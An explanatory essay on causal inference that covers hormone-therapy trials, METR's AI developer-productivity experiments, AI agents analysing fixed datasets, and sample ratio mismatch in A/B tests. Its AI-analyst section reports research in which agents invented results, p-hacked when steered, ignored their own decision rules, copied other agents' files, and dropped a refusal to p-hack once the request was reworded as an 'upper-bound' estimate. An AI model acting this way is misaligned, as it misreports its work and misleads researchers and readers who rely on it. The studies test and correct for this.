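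The results also come from questions that suit the method, because RCT-DUPLICATE left out trials that insurance records could not imitate. This applied Rubin's rejection step in advance. In 71% of the pairs that Wang and colleagues examined, the emulation used the same comparison drug as the trial or a similar one. Hernán and Robins warn that confounding can be worse when a drug is compared with no treatment, as it was for the nurses, because people who take a drug may differ more from people who take nothing than from people who take another drug. Pearce objects to treating emulation as a gold standard and, in many situations, prefers to compare evidence from studies with different weaknesses.

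### The long trial and the current labels

The Women's Health Initiative needed 40 clinical centres. *Can Biomarkers Identify Women at Increased Stroke Risk?*, a later paper based on the trial, dates enrolment from November 1993 to October 1998. The part testing oestrogen with progestin ended in 2002, after an average of more than five years of follow-up, when the monitoring board recommended stopping it because of breast cancer. The answer about heart disease came almost nine years after the first enrolment. Hernán and colleagues recruited no new participants, but they relied on questionnaires that the nurses had been filling in for decades.

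In 2003, menopausal hormones began to carry a boxed warning, the most prominent kind the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses (Dopico, 2026, *The HRT Boomerang*). The agency announced in November 2025 that it would remove most of that warning, and in February 2026 it approved new labels for the first six products. It removed statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the box. The FDA argued that in randomised studies, women who began hormones within ten years of menopause had fewer fractures and lower mortality.

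The FDA also revised the warning labels of three oestrogen patches on 30 October 2026. *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere in their labels. According to The Medical Letter, a bulletin on prescription drugs, oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body also keep a boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining.

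On the new labels, the FDA lists hormones for hot flashes, vaginal dryness and bone loss, but not for preventing heart disease. Starting early also does not reduce every risk. *Benefits and risks of postmenopausal hormone therapy* reports that, in an analysis of the Women's Health Initiative trials, the hazard ratios for breast cancer and for all cancers were higher among women who began soon after menopause than among those who began later. The Medical Letter expects more women to take hormones soon after menopause now, and would welcome long-term data on their safety.

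## METR's developer experiments: volunteers who would not work without AI

The Women's Health Initiative could test the nurses' result because thousands of women agreed to be randomly assigned to hormones or a placebo. METR has run two randomised experiments on whether AI speeds up software developers. By the second, a growing share of developers no longer wanted their use of AI to be decided at random.

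### The early-2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden.

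Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

Their forecasts were still useful in the analysis. On a simple comparison of averages, the AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer, but by luck they were also slightly harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. METR allowed for this with a regression:

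log(time taken) = a + b × (AI allowed) + c × log(forecast time without AI)

"AI allowed" is 1 or 0, and e^b − 1 is the percentage change in time at a given level of difficulty. The estimate of b was about 0.174, which means a 19% increase in time. Adjusting for the forecasts served the same purpose as adjusting for starting heights in Lanarkshire, but here a coin toss had decided the assignment, so the only imbalance to correct was due to chance.

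Becker and colleagues also checked for problems that could have spoiled the comparison. Developers failed to finish similar numbers of tasks in each group, 7 with AI forbidden and 6 with AI allowed. For tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% by the developers' own time records. The researchers found AI use in three of 54 recordings of AI-forbidden tasks.

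The trial was therefore fairly good evidence, but only about developers who knew their projects very well and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now far out of date. The true slowdown could have been much smaller than 19%, because the trial had only 16 developers and its confidence interval nearly reaches zero.

### A larger study with a less reliable answer

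METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, over three times as many tasks as before. It also cut the pay to $50 an hour.

| | First trial | Follow-up, returning developers | Follow-up, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Change in task time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
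| 95% interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that these data gave "an unreliable signal" of how AI was affecting productivity. The intervals in the table account for chance differences in which tasks were assigned AI, which were no longer the main problem.

The change from +19% to −18% is about 2.3 standard errors on the logarithmic scale, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the ten developers who came back may have differed from the six who didn't, and they may have submitted different kinds of task. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, partly because of what participants told its staff, but it regards the experiment as only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

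### Before and after the coin toss

Random assignment makes the comparison fair among the tasks developers submit, but it does not affect which tasks they submit. According to METR (2026), more developers than before said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks of their own choosing. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks estimated to take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it, a time saving of 90%.

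The comparison among the remaining developers and tasks can still be fair, but because of these refusals, its result applies to developers who are willing to work without AI, on tasks they don't mind doing that way. METR believes that only a minority of developers and tasks are missing, though the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI. It attributes the refusals more to rising expectations of AI than to the lower pay. Both changed between the two studies, so the results cannot show how much each contributed.

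Other problems arose after the coin toss and could bias the comparison itself. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Suppose AI does not affect speed, and half of all tasks take one hour while the other half take five. When AI is allowed, developers finish every task, for an average of 3 hours. When AI is forbidden, they abandon half of the five-hour tasks, so the tasks they finish average 2.33 hours. AI then appears to make tasks take 29% longer.

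METR's adjustment for forecasts would remove this error if developers had predicted the times correctly, but not if they abandoned tasks that turned out harder than expected. Abandoned tasks leave a record because METR had already assigned them, so an analyst can count them and see how long they were expected to take. There is no such record of tasks that developers never submitted.

Time was also difficult to record when developers ran several AI agents at once. A developer might start an agent, work on something else for 40 minutes, then spend 20 minutes checking the result. If the task would have taken an hour by hand, AI saved either 40 minutes or nothing, depending on whether the wait counts. Random assignment cannot balance this timing error the way it could have balanced the children's clothing in Lanarkshire, because the error occurs only when developers use AI.

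Some developers also said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. If so, the study was partly comparing how long it took to produce different things. METR judged all these later problems less serious than the missing developers and tasks.

### From 6% to 20% by assumption

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the time AI saves, because developers held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. This follows only if AI does save more time on those tasks. That is uncertain, because developers in the first trial expected AI to save them time and it slowed them down.

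In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) found some support for METR's view in the published data. AI reduced the time taken by about 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on other tasks. But TFD deliberately chose a cut-off that made this difference large, and did not calculate how much of it could be due to chance.

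Over the whole dataset, TFD estimated a saving of 6%. TFD then supposed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data. In rounded figures, the calculation goes like this:

- AI saves 7 percentage points more on the missing tasks than on the observed ones, which is the difference between 12% and 5%. That makes 13%, and averaging it with the observed 6% gives 9.5%.
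- The missing developers are like the one with the largest estimated saving, 25%. Adding 7 points for their missing tasks makes 32%, and the average of the two is 28.5%.
- The average of 9.5% and 28.5% is 19%. TFD's own figure is 20%, presumably because of rounding.

TFD warned that this could not correct for selection, because there are no data on the missing observations, and it did not offer 20% as a best guess. The share of missing tasks is also an assumption, because METR's 30% to 50% is the proportion of developers who held back any tasks, even one in twenty. The missing developers could also gain more or less than the most successful developer in the study.

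### Bounds on what is missing

Instead of choosing one value for the missing tasks, a researcher can work out the range of answers that the data allow. The calculation starts from a simple average:

average saving = share observed × saving on observed tasks + share missing × saving on missing tasks

Suppose 60% of developers' tasks enter a study, and AI saves 6% of the time on them. Nobody knows the saving on the other 40%, but it could be anything from 0% to 80%. Then

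lowest possible average = 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 0% = 3.6%

highest possible average = 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 80% = 35.6%

Statisticians call these two figures bounds. They are 32 points apart, and more tasks from the same volunteers would not bring them closer together. The overall saving could be 20%, which would require a saving of 41% on the missing tasks, but the data are just as consistent with 10% or 30%.

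If we assume that AI saves at least as much time on the missing tasks as on the others, the lower bound rises from 3.6% to 6%. METR uses this reasoning to claim that its estimate is a lower bound. Reweighting, as in the vaccine surveys, would require the stronger assumption that missing tasks are like observed ones with the same recorded characteristics.

New data can also narrow the gap between the bounds. If developers submitted half of the missing tasks, of their own choosing, 20% of all tasks would still be missing and the bounds would be 16 points apart. If METR could instead draw that half at random from a complete list of the missing tasks, those tasks could represent the rest, and only sampling error would remain. But developers would have to write that list and then do some of the tasks they most wanted to avoid.

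The range of 0% to 80% is also an assumption. If AI could make the missing tasks take up to 20% longer, the lower bound would fall to −4.4%. AI can save at most 100% of the time on a task, but there is no limit to how much longer it could make one take, so there is no lower bound without an assumption about the worst case.

### METR's other designs

METR listed six other ways to study AI and productivity:

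| Design | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More developers accept their assignments | Expensive, and too short for long projects |
| Each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing | Less reason to hold back particular tasks | More developers refuse to join, and estimates are less precise |
| One fixed task for everyone | Participants cannot choose which tasks to submit | The task may not resemble their normal work |
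| Questionnaires | Nobody has to give up AI | People misjudge how much time they save |
| Records of how developers use AI | They cover ordinary work | They don't show how long the work would have taken without AI |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | No developer has to work without AI | They don't measure people working with AI |

Assigning each developer to a single condition is less precise for the same reason that giving each Lanarkshire school one kind of milk was. Suppose 57 developers do 14 tasks each, and one-fifth of the variation in task times is between developers. Their roughly 800 tasks would then provide about as much information as 220 tasks done by 220 different people.

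METR has since tried some of the other designs. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked technical workers separately how AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. The 349 respondents gave a median estimate of 1.4 to 2 times for the change in value, but METR advises scepticism about the size of that figure. After all, the developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

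Speed and value can differ because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster. METR (2026) imagines an engineer who writes documents and changes a program. A document takes an hour with or without AI, while AI cuts a program change from five hours to one. If the engineer always spends four hours a day on each task, daily output rises from 4 documents and 0.8 program changes to 4 of each.

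With AI, the old day's work takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, a gain of 67%. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, a gain of 200%. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times program changes, it rises by 124%. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The tasks in METR's follow-up matched neither day's work, because developers chose them when AI was available but left out some they did not want to do without it.

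Records of AI use have the opposite bias. Amy Deng of METR examined 5,305 transcripts of the organisation's technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code, to see whether they could set an upper limit on the gains from AI. People tend to use AI where they expect it to help most, so transcripts contain many of the tasks that developers kept out of the experiment and few tasks on which AI is useless.

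Fixed tasks prevent this kind of selection, but METR had avoided them in the first trial because they can be unrealistic. Becker and colleagues criticised an earlier experiment in which developers built a very basic web server and worked 56% faster with AI. Such a task is unlike most software work, and AI models have probably seen many similar programs in training. METR instead let developers bring their own tasks, but this allowed them to hold tasks back in the second trial.

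### The fixed-task pilot

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot METR published on 30 November 2026, changed the design by fixing the task and having every participant use AI. Researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, which METR calls a 1.8-fold speed-up (8 / 4.4).

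This design avoids most of the problems in the follow-up. Participants never have to work without AI, and they can't submit only the tasks they like. Counting only active human time excludes time spent waiting for an agent, and the speed of the finished script is a common measure of everyone's work. People could still drop out if they were disappointed to get the older model, but they would be giving up much less than if they had to work without AI.

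However, the pilot cannot update the first trial's 19%, because nobody in it worked without AI. The two comparisons are related by

speed-up of Fable 5 over no AI = speed-up of Opus 4.6 over no AI × 1.8

and the pilot measures only the last number. If people work 1.5 times as fast with Opus 4.6 as they do alone, the total for Fable 5 is 2.7. If Opus 4.6 slows them to 0.9 times their normal speed, the total is about 1.6. Student's twin plan had the same limitation, because no child in it went without milk.

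The result also comes from a single task, which probably suits AI because an agent can run the script and immediately see whether it is faster. The blog post *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, which recommends comparing successive models in this way, warns that AI companies have strong incentives to train models on tasks with clear scores. The speed-up on such tasks may therefore be larger than in ordinary work. The post estimates that testing each new model on 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000. Using 50 tasks would address the reliance on a single task, but it would still not compare the models with people working alone.

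### Why nobody can repeat the first trial

A researcher with enough money could pay developers to work without AI today, and could perhaps give others the models of early 2025, but the developers themselves have changed. Becker and colleagues had already suggested that people who rely on AI might get worse at working without it. *cyborg evals*, another blog post, argues that this has happened, and describes a task that took people 8 hours in 2024 and would take them 20 hours now.

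Those figures may be only illustrative, but they show how the comparison could shift. Suppose a developer with AI finishes the task in 8 hours. An experiment run today would find that AI saves 60% of the time, although the developer is no faster than people were in 2024 without it. The 60% would correctly estimate what developers would lose without AI now, but it would greatly overstate how much AI has sped them up compared with 2024.

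Measuring the second quantity requires task times from people who had not yet come to depend on AI. METR has published the data from its first trial, which include 110 such tasks, although most of those developers had used AI tools before the trial began. Other researchers can reanalyse these times but can no longer collect more under the same conditions.

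## AI data analysts: many analyses of one fixed dataset

AI agents have reanalysed the task times from METR's first trial hundreds of times. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) collected nearly 5,000 analyses from agents given this dataset and two others.

Running many analyses of one dataset used to require large groups of people. In one study, 164 teams of finance researchers tested the same hypotheses on the same data, which took about 27 person-years. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) imitated that study with 150 AI agents in about 25 hours for $1,558. In the experiments for *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), an analysis cost about $1.68, so a thousand would cost less than $2,000.

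AI data analysts can run many analyses of a fixed dataset, but they add no observations to it. Their speed changes how much readers can trust a single published result, because readers can no longer assume that the researcher had time to try only a few analyses.

### What the agent decides

A researcher usually gives the agent a folder of data, a description of the variables and a question. The agent writes a program, runs it, reads the output, revises the program and eventually writes a report. Along the way, it decides whom to include, how to define the outcome, how to handle missing values, which variables to adjust for, which statistical model to use and how to calculate the standard error. With three reasonable options for each of these six choices, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible analyses.

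Often no way of analyzing the data is clearly right. Gao and Xiao asked their agents how trading volume in a large stock-market fund had changed over ten years. Some agents counted shares and others counted dollars, and this one choice explained 95% of the variation in their estimates. Both groups could be correct, since they were answering slightly different questions.

The danger comes from choosing among the analyses after seeing the results. *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for studying p-hacking, includes an invented dataset in which the treatment has no effect. It can run 25,920 analyses of these data in about twelve seconds, and 1,268 of them (4.9%) are significant at the 5% threshold. The smallest p-value in one such search was 0.001. When the software repeated the whole search on 200 datasets with no effect, it found a p-value at least that small in 64% of them, so the p-value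 adjusted for the search is 0.64.

### Three datasets and five sets of instructions

Besides data from METR's trial, Bertran and colleagues used football records to test whether referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. They also used American election surveys to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their declared ideology. They specified in advance what quantity each agent had to estimate, so the agents could not disagree merely because they were answering different questions.

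The study used four language models and five versions of the instructions. One version was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false and one as true. The other two told the agent to search for analyses that supported the hypothesis.

An AI auditor read the full record of every run and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results. The remaining 3,303 runs still produced conflicting results. In the election data, their estimates ranged from negative to positive.

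Changing the instructions from the sceptical version to the most insistent one raised the share of agents that found support for the hypothesis by 34 percentage points in the election data and by 66 points in METR's. The auditor rejected 57% of runs under the most insistent instructions, compared with 23% under the neutral ones. These rejections narrowed the gap in support but did not close it.

METR's study, the only randomised trial of the three, had the largest swing. Random assignment doesn't limit how many ways an agent can analyse the times, and METR's published interval nearly reached zero, so a small change in method could probably change whether the result was significant.

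### Beliefs and instructions

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three human teams had already tested this hypothesis on the same survey data. Most of the agents' estimates, like most of the humans', were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

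| Instructions | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| "You believe" the hypothesis and favour tougher immigration laws | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select the defensible results closest to the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code drew a different conclusion in the last row than in the first, although its estimates hardly changed. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, which could be chance.

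Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to missing decision rules. Under neutral instructions, many of Claude Code's plans defined support in advance, for example as four of six results being negative and significant. Under the selective instructions, 12 of the 20 plans had no such rule. But 18 of the 20 runs found support, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have found it too. Claude Code seems to have ignored rules as well as omitted them, and it quoted a rule from the plan in only two of its 20 final reports.

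These findings mostly agree with those of Bertran and colleagues. In both studies, telling an agent what to believe had a modest effect, and telling it to find support could have a large one. The studies appear to differ on whether the estimates move, since Bertran's agents reported smaller p-values under the insistent instructions in two of the three datasets. This may be because Bertran and colleagues recorded only the main estimate each agent chose to report, while Alizadeh and colleagues counted every estimate, an average of 53 per run for Claude Code. An agent can fit the same 53 models under either set of instructions and report a different one as its main result. The two studies also used different models and prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

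Miao and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with either study. They also used the immigration data, but found that telling agents what to believe was enough to change the results. Agents told to hold pro-immigration views reported more positive effects than agents told to hold anti-immigration views, and the gap was about 70% as large as the gap between human teams with those views. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures, which removed any real relationship.

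Miao and colleagues gave their agents more opportunity to act on a belief. Each agent fitted ten models per round for ten rounds, saw the results of each round before starting the next, and then chose one of the 100 models to report. The gap was close to zero after the first round and then grew. Miao and colleagues also compared two opposing beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with neutral instructions. Either difference could explain the conflict, but neither study tested these explanations.

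The problem would have been hard to spot from the final reports. Miao and colleagues showed 40 of the analyses to reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics, and for 31 of those analyses, most reviewers found no major error.

### A refusal that depended on the wording

In *p-hacking-skills*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues describe 640 sessions they ran in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, using data from four published papers that had found no effect. When asked directly to produce significant results, both agents refused and called it misconduct. Both complied when the researchers asked instead for an "upper-bound" estimate, to be found by trying alternative approaches and reporting the most significant one. The agents wrote programs that ran through the possible analyses and ranked them by significance. An employee could word a request to an agent on a company's testing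 platform in the same way.

How far such a search can inflate an estimate depends on the research design, and the agents had room to search in two designs. One was regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off, such as a pass mark. There the agents varied the bandwidth, which is how far from the cut-off a case can be and still count, and the kernel, which determines how much weight the nearest cases get. The other design used fixed effects to compare places or people with themselves over time, and the agents varied the fixed effects.

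A randomised trial with a single outcome chosen in advance leaves less room to search for a favourable analysis. In the simulations that come with *p-hacking-skills*, picking the best set of variables to adjust for raised the false positive rate only from 5% to 6.8%. Searching through subgroups, which is possible in any trial that records them, raised it to 21%.

Newer agents search through analyses even when the request sounds innocent. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) asked four of them for a compelling finding from simulated data in which every effect was zero. The agents reported significant results 54% to 98% of the time.

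Gunsilius and colleagues also propose a correction, which uses the fact that one can reset an agent and run it again. They repeat the agent's work on many subsamples of the data and record when it chooses the same analysis. By Bayes' rule,

corrected p-value = reported p-value × (how often the agent chooses the analysis when its result looks this good / how often it chooses it overall)

In a test on the immigration data, one agent was 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis if its result was significant, even though the agent had explicitly tried to restrain its search. Adjusting for that ratio raises a reported p-value of 0.03 to about 0.07.

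In simulations, the correction brought false positives down to nearly 5%. But it assumes that each analysis would have given a valid p-value if the researcher had chosen it in advance. An agent that always ran the same t-test on Ashby's exam marks would have a ratio of 1, so the correction would not change its misleading p-value.

### Vitamin D and depression

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents opposite goals. Both analysed the 2017–2018 round of NHANES, a US government health survey that measured vitamin D in people's blood and asked about symptoms of depression. Agent A had to find that people with more vitamin D were less depressed, and agent B had to find no relationship. Both had to use defensible methods.

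Fa and Culjak report the two results per 10 units and per 1 unit of vitamin D. On the same scale, they look like this:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in depression score per extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | −0.045 | +0.005 |
| 95% interval | −0.068 to −0.023 | −0.050 to +0.060 |
| p-value | 0.0006 | 0.855 |

Each agent delivered what its instructions asked for, but the results conflict less than you would think from the p-values. Agent B's interval is more than twice as wide as agent A's and contains agent A's estimate. B had found an analysis too imprecise to detect an association of the size A reported. That association is also tiny, since a difference of 50 nmol/L in vitamin D would correspond to about a fifth of a point on a depression score that runs from 0 to 27.

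Even if the agents had agreed, the survey could not have shown whether vitamin D prevents depression. Skin makes vitamin D in sunlight, and depressed people may spend less time outdoors, so depression could lower vitamin D. The survey measured each person only once, so no model of these data can show whether low vitamin D or depression came first.

NHANES is free to use and already attracts mass-produced papers. The blog post *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop* estimates that, for some datasets, such papers now outnumber legitimate research by ten to one.

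### A program and a claim about nature

Coding agents work well partly because they can test what they write. If a program should sort a list but returns it unsorted, the agent sees the failure and tries again. Fa and Culjak argue that analysing a fixed dataset has no equivalent step. The agent can check that its code runs and that the regression is the one it intended, but these checks can't show whether vitamin D prevents depression. Finding that out requires what they call a discriminating experiment, which collects observations that would differ depending on the answer. Here it could be a trial that randomly assigns people to vitamin D or a placebo.

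The contrast is a little too sharp, because programs can pass every test and still be wrong, and stored data sometimes do contain the fact that distinguishes between explanations, as the nurses' questionnaires did. But an agent has to be lucky to have such a dataset, and it depends less on luck if it can run its own experiments.

### Using cheap analyses to attack a result

The same low cost makes it practical to check published work. Gao and Xiao built a system of four agents. The first lists the analysis choices a paper's authors could have made, the second discards the invalid ones before anyone sees a result, the third runs the rest, and the fourth reviews the code. They applied it to ten published studies, for tens of dollars each.

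The system reproduced every paper's original estimates. But the share of valid analyses in which a conclusion kept both its direction and its statistical significance ranged from zero to 78%. Five papers described a result as robust, but their own data did not support that.

Some of the faults it found resemble those in earlier cases. One paper assigned a treatment to whole groups but calculated its standard errors at a finer level, like an analysis of Lanarkshire that ignores the schools. Of the valid analyses, 95% found an effect in the published direction, but only 3% found a significant effect. Another paper analysed a subsample selected by something that the treatment could have changed. Gao and Xiao kept the papers anonymous, so readers cannot check whether the agents were right to call these choices invalid.

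Agents can also find plain mistakes and omissions. Alizadeh and colleagues had agents reproduce an earlier paper on immigration. The agents' results differed from one published table because the table showed two significance stars for a coefficient when its own key called for one. The agents also had to guess four decisions about the sample that the paper had not described. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) also had agents reproduce social science results, and found that most errors came from papers that did not fully specify their methods.

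Fa and Culjak want researchers to go further and publish their best attempt to refute each claim that agents helped to produce. They cite POPPER, a system that Huang, Jin and colleagues presented in 2025. Given a hypothesis, an agent predicts something that should appear in the data if the hypothesis is true, tests that prediction, and then designs another test.

An agent that could keep testing until one p-value fell below 5% would eventually succeed with any hypothesis. POPPER therefore converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. The product of successive e-values has the same property, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the agent continues. One standard conversion is

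e = 1 / (2√p)

P-values of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.04 give e-values of 5, 1 and 2.5. Their product is 12.5, which is not enough for the agent to declare the hypothesis supported. If a fourth test also has a p-value of 0.04, the product rises to about 31, which is enough.

According to Fa and Culjak, POPPER did about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates, in a fraction of the time. But all its tests use existing databases, and the 5% guarantee holds only if the individual p-values are valid. At Ashby, where the tutoring did nothing, a single test of the final marks with 5,000 students per group would give an e-value above 100 billion. POPPER would do better if it also had the entrance marks and tested whether the volunteers were ahead before the course began.

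### What a thousand agreeing analyses would mean

"What exactly do I conclude on the basis of this glorified robustness analysis?" asks *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog. One can answer by adding a term to the equation for the two colleges:

estimate from one analysis = treatment effect + prior gap + sampling error + effect of the analyst's choices

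If a thousand analyses agree, the last term is probably small. Averaging their estimates does not reduce the other three terms, because those are the same in every analysis unless someone uses recorded information to remove part of the prior gap.

Even the last term may be larger than it looks, because agents can share habits or copy each other. Gao and Xiao's agents used a narrower range of methods than human teams had. The agents disagreed almost as much after receiving written reviews from other agents, but most of their differences disappeared after they saw the five top-rated reports, largely because they imitated those reports. In trial runs without strict separation, some agents found and copied other agents' files.

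Suppose a thousand agents had independently analyzed the Delphi-Facebook vaccine survey in late March 2021, when its published estimate was 11 points too high. Some would have weighted the answers by education and race and others would not, which would have shifted their estimates by about 3.5 points. The estimates would have been fairly close to each other, but even the lowest would have been about 7 points too high.

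## Online A/B testing platforms: automatic checks for broken experiments

Companies with large websites get new data from their visitors every day, unlike AI analysts working on a fixed dataset. Many use a software platform to run randomised experiments, called A/B tests. Some visitors see the existing version of a page (the control), others see a changed version (the treatment), and the company compares how the two groups behave.

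Companies run these tests because they often guess wrong about which ideas will work. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) reports that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested on its platform improved the metric they were supposed to improve.

### How a platform runs an experiment

The platform gives each visitor an identifier, often stored in a browser cookie. It combines the identifier with the experiment's name and applies a hash function, which turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. *Taxonomy Of Causes*, an online guide to faults in A/B tests, describes a system that uses this number to put each visitor into one of 1,000 buckets. For an even split, 500 buckets get the control and 500 get the treatment. A returning visitor lands in the same bucket and sees the same version.

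The platform logs what visitors do, turns the logs into metrics such as purchases per visitor, and reports the difference between the groups with a confidence interval. The employee running the test can't choose which version each visitor gets, so nobody can swap visitors between groups as the Lanarkshire teachers swapped children.

A platform can also keep the split constant over time. Suppose a company shows a new version to 1% of a million visitors on Friday and to 50% of another million on Saturday. On Friday 4% of the control group and 4.4% of the treatment group buy something, and on Saturday 2% and 2.2% do. The new version is 10% better on both days. But over the two days combined, 3.3% of the control group buys something compared with 2.2% of the treatment group, because most of the control group came on Friday, when visitors were more likely to buy.

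Kohavi (2022) advises platforms to offer few options for processing the data and to have experimenters specify any exceptions before the test starts, which leaves fewer opportunities for p-hacking. People still decide what to test, which metric to judge it by and how long to run the test.

### Counting the two groups

If a platform assigns half the visitors to each version, the two groups in the analysis should be nearly equal in size. A sample ratio mismatch is a difference from the planned split that is too large to be luck. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) gives an example with a planned 50/50 split, in which the control group had 821,588 users and the treatment group had 815,482.

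The total is 1,637,070, so each group should have about 818,535. In a fair split of N users, the number in one group has a standard deviation of √N / 2, which here is about 640. The control group is 3,053 above its expected size:

3,053 / 640 ≈ 4.8 standard deviations

The p-value is about 0.000002, so a fair split would be this uneven about once in 550,000 experiments. Yet the control group's share is only 50.2%, which would be unremarkable in a test with 1,600 users. The percentage alone doesn't show whether there is a problem, so the platform has to test the counts.

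This check can detect a design fault because the intended split is known. The exam file at Ashby had no such benchmark. But equal counts don't prove that the groups are comparable. If a fault removed the keenest users from one group and an equal number of casual users from the other, the counts would still match. A company could look for that kind of fault by comparing what the two groups did before the experiment.

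### How 6,106 users can reverse a result

Suppose the book's experiment lost 6,106 users from the treatment group, and half of them had bought something. Suppose also that 5% of people normally buy something and the new version raises this to 5.1%.

| | Control | Treatment, all users | Treatment, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 821,588 | 821,588 | 815,482 |
| Buyers | 41,079 | 41,901 | 38,848 |
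| Share who bought | 5.00% | 5.10% | 4.76% |

A real gain of 2% looks like a loss of nearly 5%, about seven standard errors from zero. The missing users matter so much because the effect is small and these users are not typical. Even if only 18% of them had been buyers, almost the whole gain would have disappeared.

Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a test on its news site, MSN, that increased the number of images in a rotating display from 12 to 16. The team expected people to use the page more, but the results showed a decrease, along with a warning that the split of users between the groups was wrong. Some people in the treatment group had clicked so much that a filter misclassified them as bots (automated visitors) and removed them from the analysis. After the team fixed the problem, the results showed a significant increase.

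A mismatch can also create an apparent effect where none exists. In the talk *A/B Tests*, Kohavi (2023) showed results from an experiment in which several metrics had tiny p-values, one with ten zeros after the decimal point. One group had 49.7% of users instead of 50%. A single bot caused the problem, and after analysts removed it, no metric showed a significant difference.

### How often it happens, and why

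*Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (Fabijan, Gupchup and colleagues, 2019), which draws on tests of more than 25 products at four companies, reports mismatches in about 6% of Microsoft's experiments. At that rate, a product with ten thousand experiments a year can expect at least one mismatch a day, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Vermeer's *Frequently Asked Questions*. LinkedIn used to find mismatches in about 10% of the experiments where it analysed only users who met some condition, such as visiting a particular page. More recently, Kohavi put the usual rate for teams new to testing at 10 to 15%. At the threshold he uses, chance alone would produce mismatches in only 0.1% of experiments.

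The fault can arise at any stage:

- **Assignment.** A bug gave one control group 499 buckets instead of 500. This hardly biases the results, because chance still decides who goes where. It is also hard to notice, since a test would need about 12 million users to have an even chance of failing Microsoft's check.
- **Delivery.** Twitter's *Detecting and avoiding bucket imbalance in A/B tests* describes a treatment that had to load extra material. On slow connections, the message recording which group a user was in was then less likely to get through, so the treatment group had too few people with slow connections.
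- **Processing.** The MSN filter removed real people because of how they responded to the treatment.
- **Analysis.** Suppose a company adds a box for coupon codes and analyses only the people who saw the box. Nobody in the control group could have seen it, so they all drop out.
- **Interference.** Users who discover that one version offers a discount may share a link to it, so that others choose their own group.

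The size of a mismatch doesn't show how much it distorted the results. Losing a bucket of users could produce a larger imbalance than losing a few hundred of the most active users, but distort the results far less.

### Fix the cause and run it again

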